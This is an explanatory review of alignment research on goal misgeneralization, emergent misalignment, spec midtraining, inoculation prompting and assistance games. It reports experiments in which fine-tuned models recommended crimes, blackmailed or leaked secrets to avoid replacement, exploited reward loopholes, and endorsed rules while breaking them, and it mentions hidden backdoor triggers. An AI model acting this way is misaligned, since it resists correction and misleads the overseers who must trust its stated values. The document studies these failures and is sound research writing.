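By average reward, the mouse with the wrong goal is better. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose training on the last column instead. They use regret, which is the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would get in a level θ and the reward that the actual policy π gets there (a policy is a rule for choosing actions):

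$$\text{regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

Here *V* is the expected reward. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, since no policy could do better there, but a method that looked for the lowest reward could waste its effort on it.

Real training never finds the best policy exactly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues suppose that it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within a small amount ε of the best. They prove that if the share of training levels that separate the goals is no larger than ε, maximizing average reward can produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly. If a share β of the new levels separates the goals, and pursuing the proxy in such a level can lose more than *C* in reward, the policy can lose more than β × *C* on average. The theorem does not predict whether this will happen, because it leaves out the learner's biases.

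Training the policy to minimize its worst-case regret prevents this. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. If the mouse keeps going to the corner, the adversary fills training with mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret comes within ε of the best possible reward in new levels, however common the separating levels are. They assume that the new levels come from the set the adversary can search, that the adversary finds the worst of them, and that the policy can see the whole level. Somewhat weaker guarantees hold if the last two assumptions fail.

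The adversary works rather like the teacher who explains "dog" by showing the poodle, since it picks cases that the learner's current guess gets wrong. But it can do this only because the reward is already correct in those rare cases. In practice, developers may not have thought about such cases, so the reward may be wrong where the method relies on it most.

The experiments partly support the theory. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze tasks and varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, networks pursued the proxy goal until this share reached about 10% in two tasks and 1% in the other. In the task with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The best method succeeded in every task at every share above zero, but it calculated each maze's exact maximum reward, which is rarely feasible outside such small environments.

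More practical versions estimate that reward from the network's best score so far. One of these versions did worse than ordinary training in a task with keys and chests. The levels that separated the goals had few chests, so the network rarely scored well on them by chance, and the adversary underestimated how much reward the network was missing. When no training level separated the goals, regret-based training succeeded only if the adversary could edit existing levels to create ones that did.

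### When nothing in training separates the goals

Friedl and colleagues consider the case where no such level is available. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same best policies in every training situation. Suppose that in some situation outside training, pursuing the unintended goal leads to very poor results by the standard of the intended one. They prove that if a training method may produce any system that performs optimally in the ambiguous environment, it may produce one that pursues the unintended goal in that situation. This doesn't conflict with the theorem about regret, which assumes that the adversary can reach situations that distinguish the goals.

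Their result about honest agents is a special case. For example, a system trained on an engineer's correct verdicts about computer code may learn to predict the engineer's opinion, which is wrong only about bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer makes mistakes during training in a pattern the system can learn, every fully capable system will predict the engineer's verdict, because a system that reported the truth would lose reward.

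Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua try to reduce the ambiguity by replacing a single training goal with many partial requirements. In their driving example, a network that imitates human drivers can improve its average score by predicting more exactly where in a wide lane a person would drive, even if it has a 50% chance of hitting a rare hazard. With separate requirements for routine driving and hazards, doing better at one can't make up for failing the other. Each requirement consists of a measure of error, a source of test situations and a maximum acceptable error. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. They use it to study how many requirements a learner must see before it will also satisfy those it hasn't seen.

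They answer this for the easier task of checking a finished model. To detect a model that clearly fails more than a fraction ε of all requirements, with a probability of at most δ of missing it, it is enough to test the following number of requirements (rounded up):

$$n = \frac{2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

If errors range from 0 to 1 and a clear failure means exceeding the limit by more than 0.1, each requirement needs only 35 test examples. If a model clearly fails more than 5% of the requirements, the chance that it passes all 120 randomly drawn ones is at most 5%, however large or complicated it is. This guarantee holds only if the developers draw the requirements independently after finishing the model. If they use the results to improve it, they need new requirements to check it again.

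Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a learner needs in order to learn the intended behaviour, but they give a training method that satisfies all the training requirements. The method assumes that a single model can satisfy every requirement by a margin, and that ordinary training can find a nearly optimal model for any weighting of the requirements. It is not guaranteed to satisfy requirements that were not used in training.

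The result also depends on the population the requirements come from. If every requirement for CoinRun put the coin at the right-hand end, a network that only moves right would pass them all.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The CoinRun researchers made two goals indistinguishable on purpose, but researchers working with language models were surprised by how far a narrow lesson could spread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They used 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected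 questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that secure code did not have this effect. The effect also largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. It seemed to depend on what the examples implied about the assistant writing them.

The model resembles a child who has heard "dog" used for a few dogs and then applies the word to cats and cows. A learner that followed the size principle would not have made this mistake. Even if nine-tenths of the requests covered by a broad rule such as "give harmful answers" involved code, 6,000 examples that all involve code would, under strong sampling, favour the narrow rule "write insecure code" by a factor of more than 10^274. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the examples more probable. It doesn't perform this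 calculation, so the absence of harmful answers about cooking or history does not count as evidence for the narrow rule.

The comparison is loose in two other ways. A child who calls a cat a dog has probably misjudged what the word covers, but the model could already write flawed code and describe bad advice before fine-tuning, so the training changed how it tends to act more than what it understands. The model also behaved badly in only a minority of its answers, whereas a child who believed that cats were dogs should call them dogs fairly consistently.

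Emergent misalignment is not universal either. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that apparently minor features of the data, such as response length, strongly affected how easily models became misaligned and recovered. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when different judges score the same answers.

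### Why the broad reading wins

Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects. One possibility is that the broad solution is easier for training to find. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is a more efficient and stable solution than misalignment on one topic. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with several different schedules for the size of the training steps. No schedule clearly improved the model's behaviour on other topics while letting it learn the financial advice equally well. However, they tested only one model on one data set, and changing the schedule may not be enough to reach a narrow solution even if one exists.

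Nadaf's explanation is that the model already represents what kind of person is speaking in a common way, whatever the topic. To find this representation, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. In each of four fields, including medicine and code, the difference in the model's internal activity lay mostly along a few directions. The directions from different fields overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf then removed or added these directions and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers.

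| | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the speaker directions removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, speaker directions added | up to 45.4% |

If fine-tuning changes the model's representation of the speaker, the change will affect its answers on every topic. But removing these directions also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the original field, so the experiment did not separate the broad lesson from the narrow one. In Nadaf's runs with code, the model misbehaved at least as often when the flawed code came with an educational purpose (4.5 to 8.0% of answers) as when it didn't (1.8 to 5.2%). The version without that purpose pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers only in the first training step. This failure to reproduce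 Betley and colleagues' result matters because their comparison is the best evidence that the model responds to the implied intention, but the size of the model may explain the failure.

A model's representation of bad speakers may come from stories in its original training text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened internal features associated with deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening just one of these features in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

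Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that fine-tuning simply turns the model into a villain. They measured how far 822 questions were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and data. When they instructed a model to be evil, distance had no consistent relation to harmfulness. The correlation is somewhat inflated, because they averaged the answers to groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. But it was close to zero for the same models before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning data clearly affected which questions got harmful answers.

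The form of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as advice or as computer code, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. This suggests that what a model learns from the examples generalizes unevenly partly because most test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

These explanations are partly compatible. A shared representation of the speaker could explain why harmful behavior spreads from one topic to another, while similarity to the training data affects how strongly it appears in each answer. They conflict over whether the same internal change causes all emergent misalignment. Nadaf found that three separately fine-tuned models had changed in nearly the same way, but all three had trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues found similar agreement among models trained on advice, but little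 between those and models trained on code. In one test, they took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

Another of Nadaf's experiments resembles the bags of marbles, where a learner discovers more about bags in general by sampling many. Nadaf kept the total amount of bad advice and code constant but spread it over four fields. This made misaligned answers more probable than the fields' separate effects would predict. However, the extra effect was about a tenth of the total, and the answers the model actually wrote did not clearly confirm it.

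Developers can't always tell from inspecting a data set what it will teach a model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 8,747 examples meant to make it favour Ronald Reagan, after people and language models had screened out anything that seemed related to him. The share of answers naming Reagan as the model's favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. But a similar data set meant to favour New York City made the same model far less likely to name the city, so even people who design a data set to instil a preference can't be sure whether it will strengthen or weaken that preference.

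Broad generalization can also help developers. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes models that had learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm. After safety training on only two topics, harassment and illegal activity, they behaved significantly better across a wide range of safety topics, including some that the researchers had deliberately removed from the training data. If this holds more generally, developers may not need examples of every kind of harm, but they still have to test how broadly the training generalizes.

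## Telling an AI system what the examples are meant to show

A parent who points at Max can add that a Dalmatian is a kind of dog, and a manager who hands over three short reports can mention that the clients never read long ones. Such remarks change the learner's prior without adding examples. Developers can try something similar with a language model, because it can also learn from explanations.

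OpenAI and Anthropic already write down how their models should behave, OpenAI in a Model Spec and Anthropic in a constitution. The usual next step is to fine-tune the model on conversations that follow the document, but these conversations often show the model what to do without explaining why.

### Reading the reasons first

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that supplies the reasons. Developers first pretrain the model as usual, by having it predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of general writing. In the new stage, midtraining, the model does the same with AI-written documents about the spec. These include internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*. Developers then fine-tune the model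 on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec requires.

Li and colleagues first tried this on a deliberately ambiguous set of examples. In the fine-tuning conversations, the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote two specs that attributed these preferences to different values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about affordability and another on documents about American values, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

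To see what each model had learned, the researchers measured how often it expressed its spec's value on subjects other than cheese. The first model consistently preferred the more affordable items in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results held on average over four training runs. Models trained on the documents but without the cheese training showed the values less strongly. The Decoder reports another control, which found that it was not enough for the value and the preferences to appear together in the documents; the documents had to explain the preferences as a consequence of the value.

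A Bayesian learner would behave in much the same way. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the assistant values affordability, 10% that the assistant values American things and 80% that the assistant has neither value. An assistant with either value would certainly have the cheese preferences, and one with neither would have them 20% of the time. Now suppose documents about affordability change the starting probabilities to 30%, 10% and 60%. The table shows the learner's confidence that the assistant values affordability.

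| | Without cheese examples | With cheese examples |
|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 10% | 28% |
| With documents | 30% | 58% |

The cheese examples fit both values equally well, so they cannot change the odds between the two. The documents set those odds. The examples are evidence that the assistant has at least one of the values, but only if the learner believes that such a value would produce the cheese preferences. This may be why the documents had to spell out the connection.

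### Do the documents change how the model reads the examples?

A model might become more pro-American just from reading pro-American documents, whatever it later learned about cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and looked for an effect beyond this. If *T* is how strongly a model expresses the value, they calculated:

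$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{examples only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither})$$

The result is positive if documents and examples together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. For the learner in the table, it is 58 − 28 − 30 + 10 = 10 percentage points.

Baines and colleagues tested two values in each of six models. Seven of the twelve results were above zero by more than chance would explain, one of them barely. Llama showed a clear effect for American values and none for affordability, while Nemo showed the reverse. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect is small and inconsistent in models of this size. Their replication was approximate, because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, and they trained each version only once.

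The formula can also miss the effect it is meant to detect. Suppose the documents had made the learner 80% sure of affordability, with 5% for American values and 15% for neither. The cheese examples would then raise its confidence only to 91%, and the formula would give −7 points, even though the learner used the documents as a prior just as before. A null result is therefore hard to interpret when the documents are persuasive by themselves.

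### A model that finds out it will be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious behaviour. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and it could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets. Researchers call harmful choices in such scenarios agentic misalignment. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations, each with one question and one answer.

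The table shows how often the models misbehaved. The figures in brackets are from Baines and colleagues, who tested the released models again.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Fine-tuned on conversations that include reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Documents first, then the same fine-tuning | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this. With the documents, Li and colleagues needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to get comparable results, but the advantage shrank as they added conversations. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B almost stopped misbehaving even without the documents.

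The scenario differed greatly from the fine-tuning conversations but less from the documents, which discussed self-preservation directly. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply an explanation from the documents to its actions. It provides less evidence about whether the model would behave well in a situation the spec's writers had not thought about.

Reasons also help when they are part of the examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those used to test the model. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values.

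A much smaller set of conversations did at least as well, although in these the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. But Claude had also rewritten each answer to match the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving better answers.

### A few examples that contradict the documents

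Baines and colleagues built a fictional shipping office, where a model assigns trading voyages to crews, to test how strongly the documents determine the model's goal. In one version, the model first reads about clerks who follow a charter that never mentions cost; in the other, about clerks who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. In both versions, it then learns the job from 8,192 examples in which the two goals lead to the same choice.

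In later tests where the two goals conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about profit. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other goal reduced the charter rate to 13% and the cheapest-crew rate to 46%.

The 98% of examples that fit both goals were no evidence about which was right, and the other 2% all contradicted the documents. A learner who thinks that one example in ten is a mistake should treat each contrary example as 9 to 1 evidence against the documents, and three of them as 729 to 1. So a Bayesian learner with a moderately strong prior would also have rejected the documents' goal, and much sooner. This is a problem for developers, because the mistakes in their data may be the only examples that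 distinguish the goal they intend from another one.

In the test with the email agent, Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the examples. The rest were informative, since they demonstrated the behaviour that the spec asked for. Misbehaviour in Qwen2.5-32B still rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, and it reached 65% without them. The documents helped, but a learner weighing 98 good examples against every 2 bad ones should have changed its behaviour very little.

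### Knowing the rules without following them

The shipping office shows that a model can understand a goal without adopting it. The charter-trained model that had seen the 164 contrary examples almost always broke the charter when doing so was cheaper. In conversation, it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that obeyed it, so asking the two models about their values would not have revealed which one to trust.

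Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts instead of giving it examples to copy, produced a similar gap. In a smaller model, the documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. When the researchers let the model reason first, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. They couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

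Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between knowledge and behaviour. Across many experimental models, those that recalled more of Claude's constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded the harmless behaviour the documents taught, whereas the reward in the shipping office fitted either goal. The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

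OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. A model about the size of o4-mini was trained on roughly 340 million tokens (word fragments) of fictional scenarios in which AIs behaved either well or badly. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the kind of scenario the model had read made no consistent difference in chat, and no difference on average when the model worked as an agent.

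This conflicts with Li and colleagues less directly than it seems to. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the scenarios, so the model wasn't trained on any demonstrations of good behaviour that the scenarios could have helped it interpret. The documents in Li and colleagues' experiments also had far less effect without demonstrations.

### The documents need interpreting too

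The reader of an explanation has to work out how broadly its words apply. Li and colleagues saw models get this wrong when comparing three specs built on the same five rules. One spec stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many detailed subrules. Models that had learned only the rules sometimes used them to justify harm. For example, The Decoder describes models arguing that their own deletion was an irreversible action of the kind a rule was supposed to prevent.

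| Share of reasoning that misused a rule | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with the values behind them | 2% | 0% |

Explaining a rule's purpose makes such readings harder to defend, because deleting a model does not defeat the purpose of a rule meant to protect people. But both additions reduced misbehaviour overall, so the experiment does not show that values work better than rules in general. The Decoder adds that concrete guidance worked better than broad principles such as behaving like an ethical human.

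OpenAI handles unclear wording partly by giving more examples. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the spec includes short requests, often near the limit of a principle, usually with one answer that follows the principle and one that doesn't. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first demanding an ethical justification. Similarly, the teachers in the rectangle game marked points just inside and just outside the boundary. OpenAI also tests whether its models interpret the spec as intended.

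A model can use documents to interpret examples and examples to interpret documents, because each can narrow what the other leaves open. This need not be circular, since the model has already seen words like "affordable" used in many contexts before it reads the documents about cheese. Words such as "harm" or "fair" are harder, because the people who wrote the spec may disagree about what they meant.

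The shipping office experiment also shows that the documents work better when they contain examples. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses in fine-tuning and covered the other two only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two in 53% of tests, compared with 19% for a model that wasn't trained on documents about the charter. The gain shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing clerks applying them to particular cases.

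### How close this comes to an overhypothesis

After hearing the name of a single whisk, a child who has learned that shape defines kinds of objects will apply the name to different objects than a child who has not. Likewise, the two cheese models started with different expectations and generalized differently from the same examples.

The AI model acquired those expectations differently from children. Children learn an overhypothesis from many categories, as Kemp and colleagues' model does from many bags of marbles, while the documents stated the conclusion directly. The documents were also much more specific. They named the value and explained the preferences the AI model was about to see, which is more like telling a child what "fep" means than teaching the child how names for objects work.

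A closer counterpart would be a model that had read about many unrelated preferences and the reasons for them, and could then work out the reason for a new set of preferences that no document mentioned. The cheese experiment doesn't test this ability. Such a model would be more useful to developers, who can't write an explanation for every goal in advance.

### Explaining an unwanted trait away

Developers can also tell a model what an example is *not* meant to show. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally, the model would pick up both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals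 instead, the model answered in Spanish but almost never used capitals.

Bayes' rule gives a reason this might work. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant habitually answers in Spanish, and that an assistant without the habit would do so 1% of the time. A Spanish answer raises the chance of the habit from 10% to 92%. But if someone had told the assistant to answer in Spanish, it would have done so with or without the habit, and the chance stays at 10%. The blue balls that an experimenter shook out of a box gave infants no information about the yellow ones for the same reason. Similarly, a manager might give an employee a good report as an example and mention that the client is an old friend, so that the employee doesn't copy its chatty tone.

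Tan and colleagues' own explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model less when the model already gives the examples a high probability. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish answers more probable, so training on them changes the model's general behavior less. To test whether the instruction works through what the model already associates with it, they first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than a direct instruction about capitals.

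The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from narrow training data to unrelated topics. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it for three data sets, and the models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code. An instruction describing subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar one that left out the errors did not. However, developers don't need to know every detail of the trait. When Tan and colleagues hid a trigger in the data that made the model misbehave, the instruction only had to mention "an unusual token", without identifying it.

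The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is a strange explanation for an example of insecure code, since nobody chose the code because the assistant was evil. Some later instructions are closer to an honest explanation. One in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tells the model that the developers want to find weaknesses in their training tasks, so exploiting a weakness counts as helpful. *Shallow Beliefs* also found that teaching a model through synthetic documents did not protect it against emergent misalignment from such exploits, so it matters how the model is given the explanation.

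### When the explanation becomes a trigger

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models often returned to the unwanted behaviour when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. This is something like becoming chatty again on hearing the word "client", which a person who understood the remark about the client would not do.

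In the most striking case, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When given a distinctive formatting request from the training data, models trained without the instruction claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction (inoculation) almost eliminated this in most runs when the test prompt left the instruction out, but restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced a substantial rate, though it varied widely between runs. A differently worded instruction caused far fewer problems.

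These models had apparently learned to associate the behaviour with a kind of prompt, without using its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. The prompts that brought the behaviour back most strongly produced internal activity closest to that of the training context, and this similarity predicted their strength better than similarity between the texts did.

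The same weakness affects the more natural explanation in Betley and colleagues' original work, where users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 models trained on those requests almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate was 7.1% when Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as class material. Training a model on answers it had written itself under the instruction helped. GPT-4.1 then gave no misaligned answers to prompts that were only similar to the instruction or opposite to it. Under the exact instruction, it still gave them 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers.

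Developers use the method despite these problems. Anthropic has reported using it on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that the method only partly protects against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work. Part of the method's effect may come from training with any fixed prompt, whatever the prompt means, which would further weaken the comparison with explanation. The results also depend on the setting. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole almost every time during training, when an instruction pointed to it, and almost never once the instruction was removed.

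One remedy is to omit the instruction from some examples of good behaviour, so that the model also learns how to act without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that this reduced the leakage of unwanted traits in all 36 comparisons with the standard method, although three of the differences could be due to chance.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues combined inoculation with midtraining in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). They invented a new token, because ordinary words bring associations that a developer can't control, and used about 300 million tokens of documents to teach a model what it meant. The token marked a quarantine in which AIs may misbehave for research, while behaving normally elsewhere. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with the token in every prompt.

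Outside the quarantine, a model with 120 billion parameters gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for one that had seen similar prompts but none of the documents. It also kept harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German. But the method did not work reliably in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and prompts that resembled the quarantine brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. An ordinary instruction describing the harmful advice, used without any documents, suppressed that advice better than this method did.

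## Treating human behaviour as teaching

Developers can only write documents about goals they can put into words. A machine could learn other goals from what people do, as a new employee might learn by watching a manager rewrite a report. The right conclusion to draw depends on whether the manager is only fixing the report or also showing the employee how to write one.

### Inferring goals from actions

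Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning: the machine sees what someone does and has to infer which reward they are pursuing. The usual method assumes that people tend to choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes. If θ is a possible goal, the probability that someone in situation *s* takes action *a* is:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, a; \theta)}$$

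Here *Q* is the total reward that a person with goal θ can expect after taking the action, and β measures how reliably they choose the best action. They choose at random when β is 0 and almost always choose the best action when β is very large. The machine uses this probability as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, with goals in place of word meanings.

The formula describes someone who pursues a goal as if nobody were trying to learn it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead describes what is now called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The human does better if the robot understands the goal, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being told to.

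These games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that most earlier examples had about ten or fewer possible reward settings, and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to improve together over many rounds, with performance measured against about 63% of the best achievable result. Under its guarantee, cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds, or about 100 times as many if the two agree beforehand on a code that links the human's actions to the assistant's behaviour.

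### Showing a task and doing it

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. A person who is allowed on the grass and just wants to get somewhere is equally likely to take either route, but one who wants to show the robot that grass is allowed will walk on the grass. Suppose the robot sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that people are merely carrying out the task, should raise the probability that grass is forbidden from 50% to 67%. A pragmatic robot, which assumes that people also choose their actions to inform it, should be certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

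People act differently when they are showing someone how to do a task than when they are just doing it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) combines inverse reinforcement learning with the teaching model of Shafto and colleagues, so its simulated teacher chooses informative routes instead of informative examples.

In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. People could reach one of the goals by going right and then up, or up and then right. The first route begins much like a trip to another goal, so the second is better evidence of where someone is heading. People who were showing a partner the goal took the more revealing route on an average of 1.8 of three trials, compared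 with 1.1 for those only doing the task, even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway. Some also swerved on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

The second experiment gave the observer more to learn, because each of three tile colours could be safe or lose the player two points, making eight possible sets of rewards. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were showing it made detours across several safe colours and often went back and forth between them. The people who were showing revisited squares 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 for the others, yet earned about as many points. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching. It recovered the rewards better from the routes of people who were showing, so a literal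 learner can benefit from good teaching without recognizing it.

### A kitchen robot that expects hints

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues brought this mutual anticipation into assistance games. They believed this was the first formal analysis of value alignment to rest on tested models of human thinking. They changed Shafto and colleagues' model so that the person informs the robot only as far as this helps the two of them finish the job, rather than teaching for its own sake.

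In their example, a person wants to make soup and the robot starts out believing they want salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. At one point the person waits instead of chopping spinach. A literal robot assumes the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out that they want soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it makes soup.

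Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal when there were four possible recipes.

| How reliably the person chooses the best action | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always | 71% | 100% |

The simulated people who worked with the pragmatic robot behaved exactly as it expected, while those who worked with the literal robot ignored what it might be inferring. The table therefore shows what the person and the robot can gain together when the robot's assumption is right, but not what happens with real cooks.

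### Where a literal robot gets stuck

A literal robot can be impossible to correct even when the person makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a game in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one move left. The person wants either a low shape or a tall one. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

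The person puts a block at the side. For someone who wants the low shape, this was the only correct move. For someone who wants the tall shape, it was one of two, so a literal robot would expect to see it only half the time. In general, if people never make mistakes, a literal robot gives each correct action a likelihood of one divided by the number of correct actions for that goal. This is the size principle, with actions in place of objects. If *b* is the robot's prior for the low shape, its posterior is:

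$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. If *b* is 20%, the side block raises the robot's belief in the low shape to only 33%. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong structure. The person can't avoid this by starting on top, because that move fits only the tall shape. If *b* is below a third, the pair will build the tall shape whatever the person does. Someone learning a word could overcome such a prior by seeing more examples, but the robot acts after seeing one.

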